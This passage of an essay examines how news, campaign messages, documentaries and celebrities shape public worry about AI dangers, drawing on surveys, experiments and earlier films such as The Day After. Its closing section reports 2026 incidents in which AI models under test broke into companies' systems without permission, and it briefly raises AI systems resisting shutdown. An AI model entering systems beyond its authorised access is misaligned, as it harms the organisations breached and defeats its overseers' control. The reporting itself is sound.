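The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want intervention, but no more willing to sign anything. It also did not change how likely they thought they were to lose their own job. The share who mentioned job losses rose by 12.1 points, but this is hard to interpret because participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue. Some may have repeated an argument they had just memorised.

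Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy preferences. This is one of the few measurements of how long the effects of messages about AI last. But if the groups shrank evenly, each had about 750 people left, and a gap of less than roughly 5 points between two groups could easily be due to chance. The follow-up could therefore have missed a 6.7-point effect that had shrunk by half. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government also came between the two surveys.

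By 2026 most Americans already expected AI to take jobs, so further warnings had fewer people left to persuade. In Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026), a poll from May, only 11% disagreed that this would happen within ten years. People agree much less about the remedy. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), respondents could choose every policy they wanted. About 40% chose a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund payments to all Americans, 37% chose free retraining and 18% chose a ban on AI. Only 9% wanted policymakers to do nothing. A story about layoffs can easily add to a general wish for action, but readers seldom learn from it which of these policies would help.

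### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

News about AI companions has centred on a few deaths. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI, which made the companion chatbot he had used. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide and his conversations with ChatGPT.

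Trippenbach and colleagues used Google's public search data to trace the reaction. Worldwide searches for "AI suicide" jumped with the coverage of each case, as they had in April 2023 after reports about a man in Belgium. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, rising slightly when scientists and executives published their statement on extinction in May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, then rose along with searches for "AI suicide".

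Both boys had died months before the lawsuits that made the news. People searched when they heard about the deaths, so the coverage must have caused the jump in searches. The evidence is less clear for jobs, because layoffs and reports of layoffs tend to come at the same time.

A search shows curiosity, though, which may pass without changing what anyone fears most. Many people who typed "AI suicide" were presumably looking for the news story. The comparison also depends on the search terms, because somebody who has just read about a lawsuit over a suicide will probably use that word, while somebody worried about a machine takeover might search for "superintelligence" or the name of a film. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting engagement.

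Worry about AI companions was already widespread before the Raine coverage. When the Seismic Foundation polled parents in June 2025, 52% were worried about their children forming even a friendship with an AI, and the Reuters/Ipsos poll on companions came out on August 19, a week before the Raine lawsuit. Reports about Setzer might explain those answers, but measuring their effect would require answers to the same questions from before October 2024. Long-standing fears about children and social media may also have made parents more likely to expect harm from chatbots.

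Coverage of Setzer and Raine seems to have given people examples of AI harm. In focus groups, participants repeatedly brought up both boys when they talked about the worst that AI could do. The likely mechanism is the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of a case. A parent who remembers both cases may therefore overestimate how often such deaths happen. The Raine case may also have led people to see more kinds of chatbot as dangerous, because he used a general-purpose chatbot that many families have at home, whereas Setzer used an app designed for companionship.

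### Warnings that make people doubt the truth

Coverage of misinformation teaches readers that AI can fake videos, which may lead them to doubt genuine ones. Coverage of jobs and AI companions doesn't have this side effect.

*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two survey experiments on warnings about deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made videos of people saying or doing things they never said or did. The warnings made participants more likely to think real political videos were fake, and did not help them tell real videos from manipulated ones.

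Studies of written news found a similar result. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020), Clayton and colleagues found that a general warning about misleading articles reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, tips for spotting falsehoods and ordinary media coverage of misinformation in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three made people less likely to believe false information, but also made accurate information seem less credible.

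Even a small loss of trust in accurate news can matter, because most people see many more true stories than false ones. Suppose someone reads 100 stories, of which 90 are true and 10 are false, and believes 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. If a warning cuts both rates by 10 percentage points, the reader rejects one more false story and nine more true ones. Whether the warning does more good than harm depends on the stories, since believing one false claim about a vaccine could do more damage than disbelieving nine true reports about local politics.

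People's fear of misinformation also depends on how gullible they think others are. In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison called people's tendency to think that the media influence others more than themselves the "third-person effect". Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, surveyed about 1,200 people in Britain and the United States. The best predictor of how dangerous people considered misinformation was their belief that others were easier to fool than they were, especially when the others were strangers rather than friends or family. People who worried more were also more willing to share alarming stories about misinformation, which could spread the worry further.

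These surveys show a correlation, so the worry may cause the low opinion of strangers rather than result from it. But they may help explain why misinformation ranks so high in polls, even though Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that documented use of AI for manipulation was not yet widespread. At most half of a population can be harder to fool than its typical member, so if nearly everyone fears for strangers but feels safe themselves, many people are misjudging strangers or themselves.

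### A test of eighteen messages

Knowing which dangers people worry about does not show which ones would get them to act. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore asked 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, which of 18 short messages about AI would make them most likely to do something such as sign a petition. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction.

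The researchers used MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling), in which people see a few items at a time and pick the most and least compelling. Each participant answered 15 such questions, each with four randomly chosen messages.

A smaller version shows how this produces a ranking. Suppose a woman judges five messages, about children, jobs, weapons, inequality and extinction. She answers five questions, each covering four of the five messages.

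| Message left out | Most compelling | Least compelling |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Jobs | Extinction |
| Jobs | Children | Extinction |
| Weapons | Children | Extinction |
| Inequality | Children | Extinction |
| Extinction | Children | Inequality |

A simple score for each message is the number of times she picked it as most compelling minus the number of times she picked it as least compelling, all divided by the number of times she saw it. Each message appeared four times, so children scores 1, jobs 0.25, weapons 0, inequality −0.25 and extinction −1. The scores rank all five messages, though she never had to put them in order herself. Her two picks in each question settle five of the six possible comparisons between four messages, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown.

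MaxDiff avoids the ties that rating scales allow, but its scores are only relative. The woman in the example might be ready to sign a petition about all five dangers, or about none, and her scores would be the same either way. Extinction's score of −1 means only that the other messages appealed to her more, so the extinction message may still have moved her.

Jobs came first in the test, children second and extinction last. Messages about children gave the most consistent results, while scores for mental health messages varied widely. One message pulled the mental health average down: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme would have averaged about zero. With three messages per theme, one weak slogan can make a whole subject look unpopular. Trippenbach and colleagues report that theme mattered more than style, which makes bad writing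 a less likely explanation for extinction's low score, but they tested only a few ways of presenting extinction.

Extinction ranked last or second to last of the six themes for most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The messages about children probably did better because the test took place eight weeks after news of the Raine lawsuit. Global security concerns at the time may also have helped the messages about weapons, as Trippenbach and colleagues suggest. The order might have been different if the test had followed a month of prominent extinction warnings, such as September 2026.

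The test also measured what people said would move them, which can differ greatly from what they do. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, nearly 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% of the sample signed one through the link at the end of the survey. If willingness shrinks by the same proportion for every danger, the themes would stay in the same order. The order might change, though, because a few people terrified of extinction could do more than many who are mildly concerned about jobs.

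### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any of them applies to AI.

They argue that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so they cling to their existing views and dismiss the message. But the children theme did well even though focus groups associated it with two boys' deaths, and messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than those about extinction. The theory is also in doubt, because researchers at 21 laboratories failed to reproduce one of its classic findings in *Many Labs 4* (2022).

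Their next reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but most people guess far less. Someone who makes this mistake may find it absurd that today's chatbots could lead to uncontrollable machines within a few years, which could well make extinction seem remote. However, the same mistake should also make people underestimate how many jobs AI will be able to do, yet the public still put job losses first.

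Their last reason is that people respond less to dangers they can't relate to their own lives. This fits the results better, since most people have had a job or know a child. Trippenbach and colleagues use the same idea to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion. Its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

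The personal connection evidently extends to relatives and perhaps to the wider community. The messages about jobs and children appealed most to people aged 65 and over with adult children, although many people in this group no longer work. Child-related messages also ranked second among people without children. Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption* reports a June 2026 poll in which 53% of Americans worried that AI could put a job in their household at risk. Because the question covered the whole household, retired people could also answer yes.

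A simpler explanation is that participants chose messages about problems that a petition might solve. It is easy to imagine a representative voting for a law that requires chatbot companies to protect children, but much harder to see what one signature would do about superintelligence. The Oxford dissertation on fear appeals fits this explanation, since support for regulation seemed to depend more on confidence that it could work than on fear. Researchers could test this by adding a specific, believable remedy to half of the extinction messages.

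### Should campaigners talk about nearer harms?

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to begin with jobs, children and relationships. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and they have a stake in the answer because they want public pressure for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. Seismic's earlier polling had already identified jobs and relationships as promising subjects, so the message test supported a strategy the team favoured from the start. But they also say that warnings of extinction persuaded them, so they have little reason to want those warnings to fail.

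Trippenbach and colleagues argue that politicians can leave AI to lobbyists because voters rank it below many other problems. In their view, a scandal such as a teenager's suicide changes that, and some of the rules it prompts could also help with other AI risks. If a legislature responds by requiring safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, the same auditors can later look for signs that a system resists being shut down. They compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually joined into one political cause.

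The scandal may also lead to much narrower rules. Legislators shocked by a suicide could require age checks and parental controls, then consider the problem solved, though neither measure would address an AI system with its own goals. Trippenbach and colleagues recognise this danger and say that campaigners must deliberately connect the nearer harm to broader rules. That is hard to do when a campaign's supporters joined for another reason.

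In experiments on automation, stories about machines replacing workers made people more worried but usually didn't change which policies they wanted. Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected the threat to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. These findings are hard to reconcile with jobs coming first in a test about taking action, and suggest that the ranking partly reflects how much people care about the subject.

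Campaigns about job loss could also put people off politics. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, analysed a survey of about 37,000 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI mainly replaces workers were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology than those who thought it creates jobs, even after the researchers accounted for other differences between the two groups. In LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy*, Granulo suggests telling people that democratic choices can shape the future of AI. Campaigns could include that message, which headlines about layoffs usually omit.

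Another objection is ethical. A campaigner who thinks extinction is the greatest danger, but talks only about harm to children because that message tests better, hides the main reason for the campaign. Supporters who find out may feel used. The objection is weaker if the campaigner sincerely cares about both dangers and says so. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also give little reason to fear that mentioning extinction would make people worry less about harm to children.

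The advice also dates from November 2025, when Trippenbach and colleagues saw no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risk. Less than a year later, most Americans in Quinnipiac's poll were concerned about a threat to human survival. The poll makes it harder to argue that most people shut out the subject, but it doesn't refute Trippenbach and colleagues, because people can be concerned without acting.

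The case for campaigning on children's safety is fairly good, because the messages worked consistently, the remedies are easy to understand and real cases have already increased interest in regulation. The case for campaigning on jobs is weaker, because worry is common but people disagree about what to do. Neither result is a good reason to stop talking about extinction. A campaign group could settle much of this by sending different messages to randomly chosen people on its mailing list and counting how many write to their representative.

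## Documentaries, dramas and famous messengers

Campaign groups test which messages about AI might get people to act. Films and celebrities reach many people who would never open a campaign email, but their effect on opinion is harder to measure because viewers choose what to watch. Some viewers may also respond to a famous presenter more than to the argument.

Suppose that after a documentary presented by a film star, 50% of viewers put extinction first among AI dangers, compared with 30% of people who didn't watch. An earlier survey shows that 42% of the viewers already put it first, so 12 points of the 20-point gap reflect who chose to watch, and the other 8 came after the film. In an experiment, similar people see the same film with an unknown presenter, and the share rises by 5 points. The film's content then accounts for 5 of the 8 points and the star's fame for 3.

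The calculation assumes that people who didn't watch stayed at 30%. They may have changed too, since a big film also brings reviews, interviews and arguments at work. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would then miss part of the film's effect.

### Two documentaries about AI

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in US cinemas on March 27, 2026. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, was about to become a father and wanted to know what AI would mean for his child. *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026) sorts the film's interviews into roughly four groups. Roher first meets people who expect misery or extinction, then people who expect enormous benefits, then people who might help him steer between the two, and finally the heads of AI companies.

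Viewers of *The AI Doc* hear about existential risk early, but the film also touches on other dangers. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) recommends it as a way to understand what AI means for jobs, surveillance, relationships and children. The Center is a campaign group whose co-founders appear in the film. The British Board of Film Classification's content advice, *The AI Doc* (2026), lists references to suicide and child sexual abuse.

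In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), Tristan Harris, one of the Center's co-founders, says that AI development follows the logic of an arms race, with companies and countries competing for supremacy instead of building guardrails. Such competition could lead to several of these dangers, including uncontrollable machines and companion chatbots that companies release before testing them properly.

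Roher interviewed Emily Bender, the linguist who argues that warnings of extinction distract from real harms, but she disliked the film. Muldowney and Bender say it promotes "doomer-booster" hype, meaning that its pessimists and optimists both exaggerate what AI can do. They say Roher did not challenge dubious claims, including that AI generates images "from scratch", when image generators depend on vast collections of existing pictures. They also object that he interviews company chief executives after seeming to conclude that they hold all the power.

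Bender has long taken a side in this dispute, so the review is not neutral. But its description of the running order is specific enough to check, and it supports the complaint that the film gives prominence to industry voices and people warning of extinction. The running order does not show whether the film makes viewers care less about other harms, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines give little reason to expect that it does.

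Bender also appears in *Ghost in the Machine* (2026), directed by Valerie Veatch, and much prefers it. Both films premiered at that year's Sundance festival. Veatch interviewed about three dozen experts, and her film traces AI back to the links between early statistics and eugenics, the movement to improve the human population through selective breeding. According to Muldowney and Bender, the film also covers the environmental damage and exploitative working conditions behind AI. In this threat model, people and companies are already doing the harm.

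Few people saw *The AI Doc* in a cinema. It took in $1,271,825 over two weeks in 786 US cinemas, about half of it on the opening weekend (The Numbers, 2026). At an assumed $12 a ticket, that is about 106,000 people, or one American in 3,200. A national poll of 1,000 people would probably not include any of them.

The film may have reached far more people at home. The Center for Humane Technology announced in September 2026 that the film was on Netflix, where hundreds of millions of people could now see it, but that is the number of people with access, not the number who watched. *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary about social media in which Harris also appears, shows how large a streaming audience can be. Netflix said that 38 million households chose to watch it in its first four weeks, although at the time the company counted anyone who watched for two minutes.

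*Ghost in the Machine* is also streaming, including on a PBS channel on YouTube. Weitzman (2026) reviewed a third documentary, Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, and found it enlightening but anxiety-provoking. There seem to be no public data on how any of these films changed viewers' opinions, so the best guide is research on earlier films about disasters.

### The Day After

On November 20, 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States and its effects on ordinary people in the Midwest. *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, or 62% of the households watching television at the time. The publicity began weeks earlier, so researchers had time to question people before and after the broadcast.

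Fiske (1986) reviewed dozens of these studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*. The clearest effect was that people spent more time thinking about nuclear war, but this faded after several weeks. People who hadn't watched also thought about it more, so the surrounding publicity probably mattered more than the film.

After seeing the film, people were also more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food supplies and their own chances of surviving. Some, particularly people with less education, were more worried, and the emotional effect lasted at least two weeks.

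However, the film didn't change which nuclear policies people wanted. More than a dozen papers agree on this, although their samples ranged from classrooms to the whole country and their final questions came minutes to months after the broadcast. For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film. Views on weapons and nuclear war had not changed, but support for President Reagan had risen, even though many people had expected the film to discredit his arms policies.

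Fiske offers several reasons why policy views did not change. About 77% of Americans already supported a freeze on nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union also agreed to one, which left little room for an increase. The film showed the consequences of a war but did not discuss how to prevent one. Political opinions also tend to come from people's social groups and lifelong values, which one evening of television is unlikely to change.

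Two families on a television news programme reacted to the film in line with their existing opinions. According to Overpeck, the Levys supported nuclear deterrence and called the film propaganda, while the Bartons supported a nuclear freeze and called it a slap in the face to complacent people. Both families thought the film opposed deterrence, but they disagreed about whether that was good. Viewers of *The AI Doc* could likewise agree that it warns of extinction and still draw opposite conclusions about AI companies.

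The studies disagree about whether the film made people feel powerless. Fiske concludes that it had essentially no effect on how likely people thought nuclear war was, or on whether they believed they could help prevent it. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) reports changes in both, based on surveys of households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. People felt less able to make a difference, but were more likely to say they intended to campaign against nuclear war. People don't always act on such intentions, and Fiske found that most of those who contacted antinuclear groups after the film wanted information.

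A film can also matter by influencing one powerful viewer. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that *The Day After* "left me greatly depressed". According to GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), the former television producer David Craig argues in a book that the film helped end the Cold War. Overpeck is more sceptical and sees no immediate effect on foreign policy, since Reagan still insisted on placing new missiles in Europe and arms talks did not resume for more than a year. A survey of the public can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what changed Reagan's mind.

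Bruce Reed, President Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press in 2023 that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain and found more to worry about. Biden signed an executive order on AI that autumn, but the White House had been working on AI policy for months, so the film can't have been the main reason for the order.

### More worried but less convinced

The 2004 disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* resembles some AI stories because it presented a danger few viewers had imagined. In the film, global warming shuts down an ocean current, and an ice age arrives almost at once. Researchers studied its audiences in the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan.

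In the United States, Anthony Leiserowitz's *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) used two national surveys, one a week before the film's release and another four weeks later. The second included extra people who had seen the film, so that Leiserowitz could compare viewers with non-viewers. *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) surveyed cinema-goers in six German cities immediately before and after the film, and *Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) did the same in Norwich, England. Neither European study had a comparison group. The American percentages come from Leiserowitz's later account of the research, *The Day After Tomorrow*.

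| Study | Comparison | Concern or willingness to act | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiserowitz, United States | Viewers against non-viewers | 83% against 72% concerned about global warming | More than 80% against 72% expected it to bring more intense weather |
| Reusswig and colleagues, Germany | 1,118 viewers before and after | Willingness to act rose | Share calling climate change "very probable" fell from 41.8% to 25.7% |
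| Lowe and colleagues, England | 301 viewers before and after | Average concern rose from 4.20 to 4.39 out of 5 | Rated likelihood of experiencing climate change in their lifetime fell from 5.55 to 5.32 out of 8 |

In England, the film made people more worried about climate change but less sure that they would live to see it. The rise in worry was small, about 0.2 of a standard deviation. Whether the film appears to have succeeded depends on whether researchers measure worry or belief.

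Reusswig and colleagues suggest that Germans expected climate change to bring gradual warming, so their doubts about the film's sudden ice age spread to climate change. They call this speculative, but it fits what people told Lowe and colleagues in discussion groups a month later. One participant complained of not knowing "where the truth ended and Hollywood started".

The German figures show again why researchers should not count only the people whose answers rose. Of the 1,103 people who answered the question about probability both times, 310 became less sure that climate change would happen, 119 became surer and 674 didn't change. By the rule the Existential Risk Observatory used for AI warnings, the film would have had an 11% success rate, even though more than twice as many people became less sure.

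The American viewers were more convinced than non-viewers, which seems to contradict the European results. One reason may be that the American study compared two groups of people, and some of the difference between them probably existed before the film. Leiserowitz adjusted for demographics and politics, but people of the same age and party can still differ in how much they care about the climate. In Germany, 35.9% of the audience gave interest in the climate as a reason for coming.

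In England, only 5% gave a similar reason, while 74% said they had liked the trailer. But the two surveys offered different answer options. The German team also said that their survey was about climate and came from a climate research institute, which may have encouraged people to claim an interest. The English team gave only the name of their university and also asked about terrorism, poverty and AIDS.

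Leiserowitz concludes that a film can change opinion "at scale". About 10% of Americans saw *The Day After Tomorrow*, and viewers were 11 points more likely than non-viewers to be concerned. Even if the film caused the whole difference, it would have raised national concern by only 1.1 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. Publicity could have added to this by affecting non-viewers, as it did for *The Day After*.

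Greater concern did not make global warming a priority either. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* found that both viewers and non-viewers were highly concerned about global warming but less worried about it. Leiserowitz thinks this helps explain why Americans ranked it low among national problems. Americans now rank AI similarly low.

The English results also bear on the distraction hypothesis. After seeing the film, people were more worried about radioactive waste and the loss of plant and animal species, though the film was about neither, and no less worried about terrorism, poverty or AIDS. Lowe and colleagues suggest that people see environmental problems as connected. If people also see AI risks as connected, a film about AI causing extinction could make them slightly more worried about chatbots' effects on children too.

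### What remains after a month

Documentaries often make people more willing to act, but much of the effect fades before they do. Jessica Nolan's *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2010) studied cinema-goers and students who watched the former US vice president Al Gore's 2006 climate documentary. Afterwards, they knew more, were more concerned and were more willing to cut their own emissions. But a follow-up a month later found little change in behaviour, according to The Conversation's *Ten years on*.

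Sales records give a better measure of action because they don't depend on what people say about themselves. The Conversation describes an analysis that found 50% more purchases of voluntary carbon offsets (payments for projects that reduce emissions elsewhere) in areas where cinemas showed the film. The analysis compared areas rather than individuals, so it includes people who heard about the film from a neighbour. However, few people had been buying offsets before, and there was little sign that people bought them again a year later.

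Long follow-ups are rare, partly because viewers are hard to keep in touch with. Howell (2014) discusses such problems in *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications*, which concerns research on *The Age of Stupid*, a climate film set in a ruined future. In the first part of the project, Howell found that British viewers were more concerned and more motivated immediately after the film, but these increases had disappeared 10 to 14 weeks later. Most of the audience had already been unusually concerned about the climate, as the Harvard audience was about AI.

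Someone who watches *The AI Doc* will probably hear about AI again within days, which may keep the subject in mind for longer. But these reminders may not be about the same danger. A viewer who leaves the cinema afraid of extinction and then reads a month of stories about layoffs could easily come to put jobs first.

### Science fiction and killer robots

Most people encountered dangerous AI in fiction before they used a chatbot. The best-known stories are about machines that turn on humanity, but two from 2013 anticipated today's worries about AI companions. In the film *Her*, a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system. In "Be Right Back", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, a grieving woman talks to software that imitates her dead partner.

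The effects of decades of such stories are difficult to measure because almost nobody has avoided them, so researchers compare people who watch a lot with people who watch little. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan's *Television, Continuity, and Change* (2021) combined five decades of cultivation research and found an average correlation of about 0.1 between television viewing and the beliefs it was supposed to encourage. This means that viewing accounts for about 1% of the variation in people's answers.

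The link could be stronger for films about a particular danger. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, Young and Carpenter (2018) found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval. But people who already distrust such weapons may enjoy these films more. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, pictures of film villains had no clear effect by themselves.

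Fiction may influence what people imagine more than how much they worry. Some people mention *Terminator* in answer to Pew's open question about AI's risks. The film gives them a villain and a route to disaster, which a news story may leave out. It could also make the danger easier to dismiss, because someone who associates extinction with a time-travelling robot may hear a scientist's warning as another film plot.

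### What a famous name adds

The best evidence that fame changes behaviour comes from outside AI. In May 2013 the actor Angelina Jolie wrote in *The New York Times* that she had chosen to have both breasts removed because she had a mutation in the BRCA1 gene, which greatly raises the risk of breast cancer. *Do celebrity endorsements matter?* (Desai and Jena, 2016) used insurance records to count BRCA tests among American women. In the 15 working days after the article, the daily rate rose from 0.71 to 1.13 tests per 100,000 women, an increase of about 60%. There was no such rise in the same weeks of 2012.

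Many of the extra tests probably went to women who needed them less. Among women who took a test, the share who had a mastectomy within 60 days fell from 10% to 7%, which suggests that the newly tested women had a lower risk. Borzekowski and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 Americans for *The Angelina effect* (2014). About three-quarters knew Jolie's story, but fewer than one in ten had the information to interpret her risk correctly. A celebrity can evidently draw attention to a danger without giving people an accurate idea of who faces it.

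One political example is Oprah Winfrey's endorsement of Barack Obama in the 2008 Democratic primary, the first time she had endorsed a presidential candidate. Garthwaite and Moore (2013), in *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?*, compared places where many people subscribed to Winfrey's magazine or bought her book club's picks with places where few did. Obama did better where she had more followers, and they estimate that the endorsement brought him about a million votes. The same measures did not predict how well Obama had done in earlier elections, which makes it less likely that her followers simply preferred him already.

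Oprah Winfrey's endorsement of Obama may have worked by making him look more likely to win. In *The Oprah Factor* (2008), Pease and Brewer showed randomly chosen people news about the endorsement. These people didn't like Obama any better than others did, but they thought he was more likely to win and said they were more likely to vote for him. A celebrity may therefore be able to make a cause look winnable without changing what people think of its merits.

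Jolie's readers could ask for a test and Winfrey's followers could vote, but a person who hears a famous actor warn about superintelligence has nothing so obvious to do. This is a good reason to expect celebrities' warnings about AI to change behaviour less, even if they draw as much attention.

### Winfrey, podcasts and a royal signature

Winfrey presented a prime-time television special, *AI and the Future of Us*, in September 2024. Her guests included OpenAI's Sam Altman, Bill Gates, FBI director Christopher Wray, and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology. The programme covered crime, fake videos, the race between companies, and the benefits of AI in medicine and education. Winfrey hosted a discussion rather than endorsing a side, so the million votes linked to her 2008 endorsement are weak evidence of the special's effect. If it changed which danger viewers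 put first, the guests and the order of topics may have mattered as much as her fame.

Long podcast interviews combine a famous guest with a host whom regular listeners trust. In June 2025 Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI's dangers for about an hour and a half on *The Diary of a CEO*, one of the world's most popular podcasts. The interview was several times longer than Soares's opening talk at Harvard, and listeners may hear little opposition in this format. But people choose their podcasts, and download figures don't show how many listeners finished an episode or already agreed with the guest.

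The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Its signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Meghan, the musician will.i.am, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The list could reach supporters of both American parties, since people who distrust Bannon may listen to Rice, and vice versa.

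The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said that superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe, or should never be developed. But the interviews took place before the statement came out, so the poll can't show whether the signatures persuaded anyone. Searches for "AI extinction" rose only slightly after the 2023 statement on extinction, whose signers were mostly scientists and executives.

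Researchers could isolate the effect of the names by giving randomly chosen people the same warning signed by different messengers, such as a computer scientist, an actor, a politician or nobody. Experiments on AI messages often remove the messenger instead. Battiston and colleagues, for example, attributed their statements about jobs to a fictitious politician so that participants would have no earlier opinion of the speaker. This design tests the argument but not what a famous person would add to it. The messenger's effect is also hard to isolate in the extinction warnings AI insiders gave in September 2026, because their jobs were part of the message.

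### Was nuclear war easier to imagine?

If Trippenbach and colleagues are right that *The Day After* worked because its viewers were already familiar with the threat of nuclear war, a film about an AI takeover should have less effect.

The research from the 1980s supports only part of this argument. The film made people think more about nuclear war, but it did not change which policies they wanted. Most Americans had not pictured nuclear war in much detail beforehand. Fiske reports that when people described it in surveys, they used about twice as many abstract phrases, such as "utter destruction", as concrete images, and spoke more of ruined buildings than of injured people. The film seems to have supplied details that viewers lacked, and a film about AI could do the same.

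*The Day After* may have had less effect because people had heard about nuclear weapons for almost 40 years and had firm opinions about them. Fewer people have settled views on AI. At Harvard, the people who knew least about the arguments that AI could cause extinction changed their estimates most. A good documentary could therefore change beliefs about AI more than *The Day After* changed beliefs about nuclear war.

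The greater difficulty is that people agree less about what an AI disaster would look like. Viewers in 1983 knew the missiles existed and what they could do, so they had no reason to doubt the basic story. A film about AI has to persuade viewers that the danger is real before showing the consequences. If its scenario seems absurd, they may become more worried but less sure of the danger, as German audiences did after watching the sudden ice age.

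Support for regulating AI may also have little room to grow, as was the case with support for a nuclear freeze in 1983. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 86% of Americans already wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards. A film is more likely to affect how often those people think about the subject or how strongly they feel about it, and a poll question about agreement would not measure either.

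*The Day After* also had a larger audience. About four in ten Americans watched it on the same evening and could talk about it the next day. The Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* points out that such shared television events have become rare as the audience for traditional networks has broken up. Even if as many people eventually stream *The AI Doc*, they will watch it over many months, and it may never prompt the burst of conversation that in 1983 affected even people who hadn't watched *The Day After*.

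*The AI Doc* has an advantage over *The Day After* in giving viewers ways to act. Fiske found that antinuclear activists differed from other Americans mainly in thinking about nuclear war often and believing that they could help prevent it. *The Day After* made people think about nuclear war more often for a few weeks but did not strengthen their belief that they could help prevent it. Center for Humane Technology's page for people who have seen the newer film, also titled *The AI Doc*, offers a discussion guide, a list of proposed laws and a movement to join. These could help worried viewers act, although most people who use them will already have been convinced by the film or something before it.

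## The wave of AI warnings in 2026 and the polls around it

People will watch *The AI Doc* over many months, but in September 2026 a warning that AI could kill everyone reached a mass audience in two days, and pollsters were asking Americans about AI within the week. That September is the closest thing yet to a real-world test of how extinction coverage affects opinion. But most of that month's polls asked new questions, which makes it hard to compare their results with earlier ones. AI systems had also broken into real companies' computers that summer, so people may have been reacting to those events as well as to the warning.

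### From the July break-ins to Jacob Coxon's resignation

In July, OpenAI models being tested breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's agents entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Ground News' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Says AI Labs 'Gambling With Our Lives'*. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

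On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of developing AI irresponsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In a post on X quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

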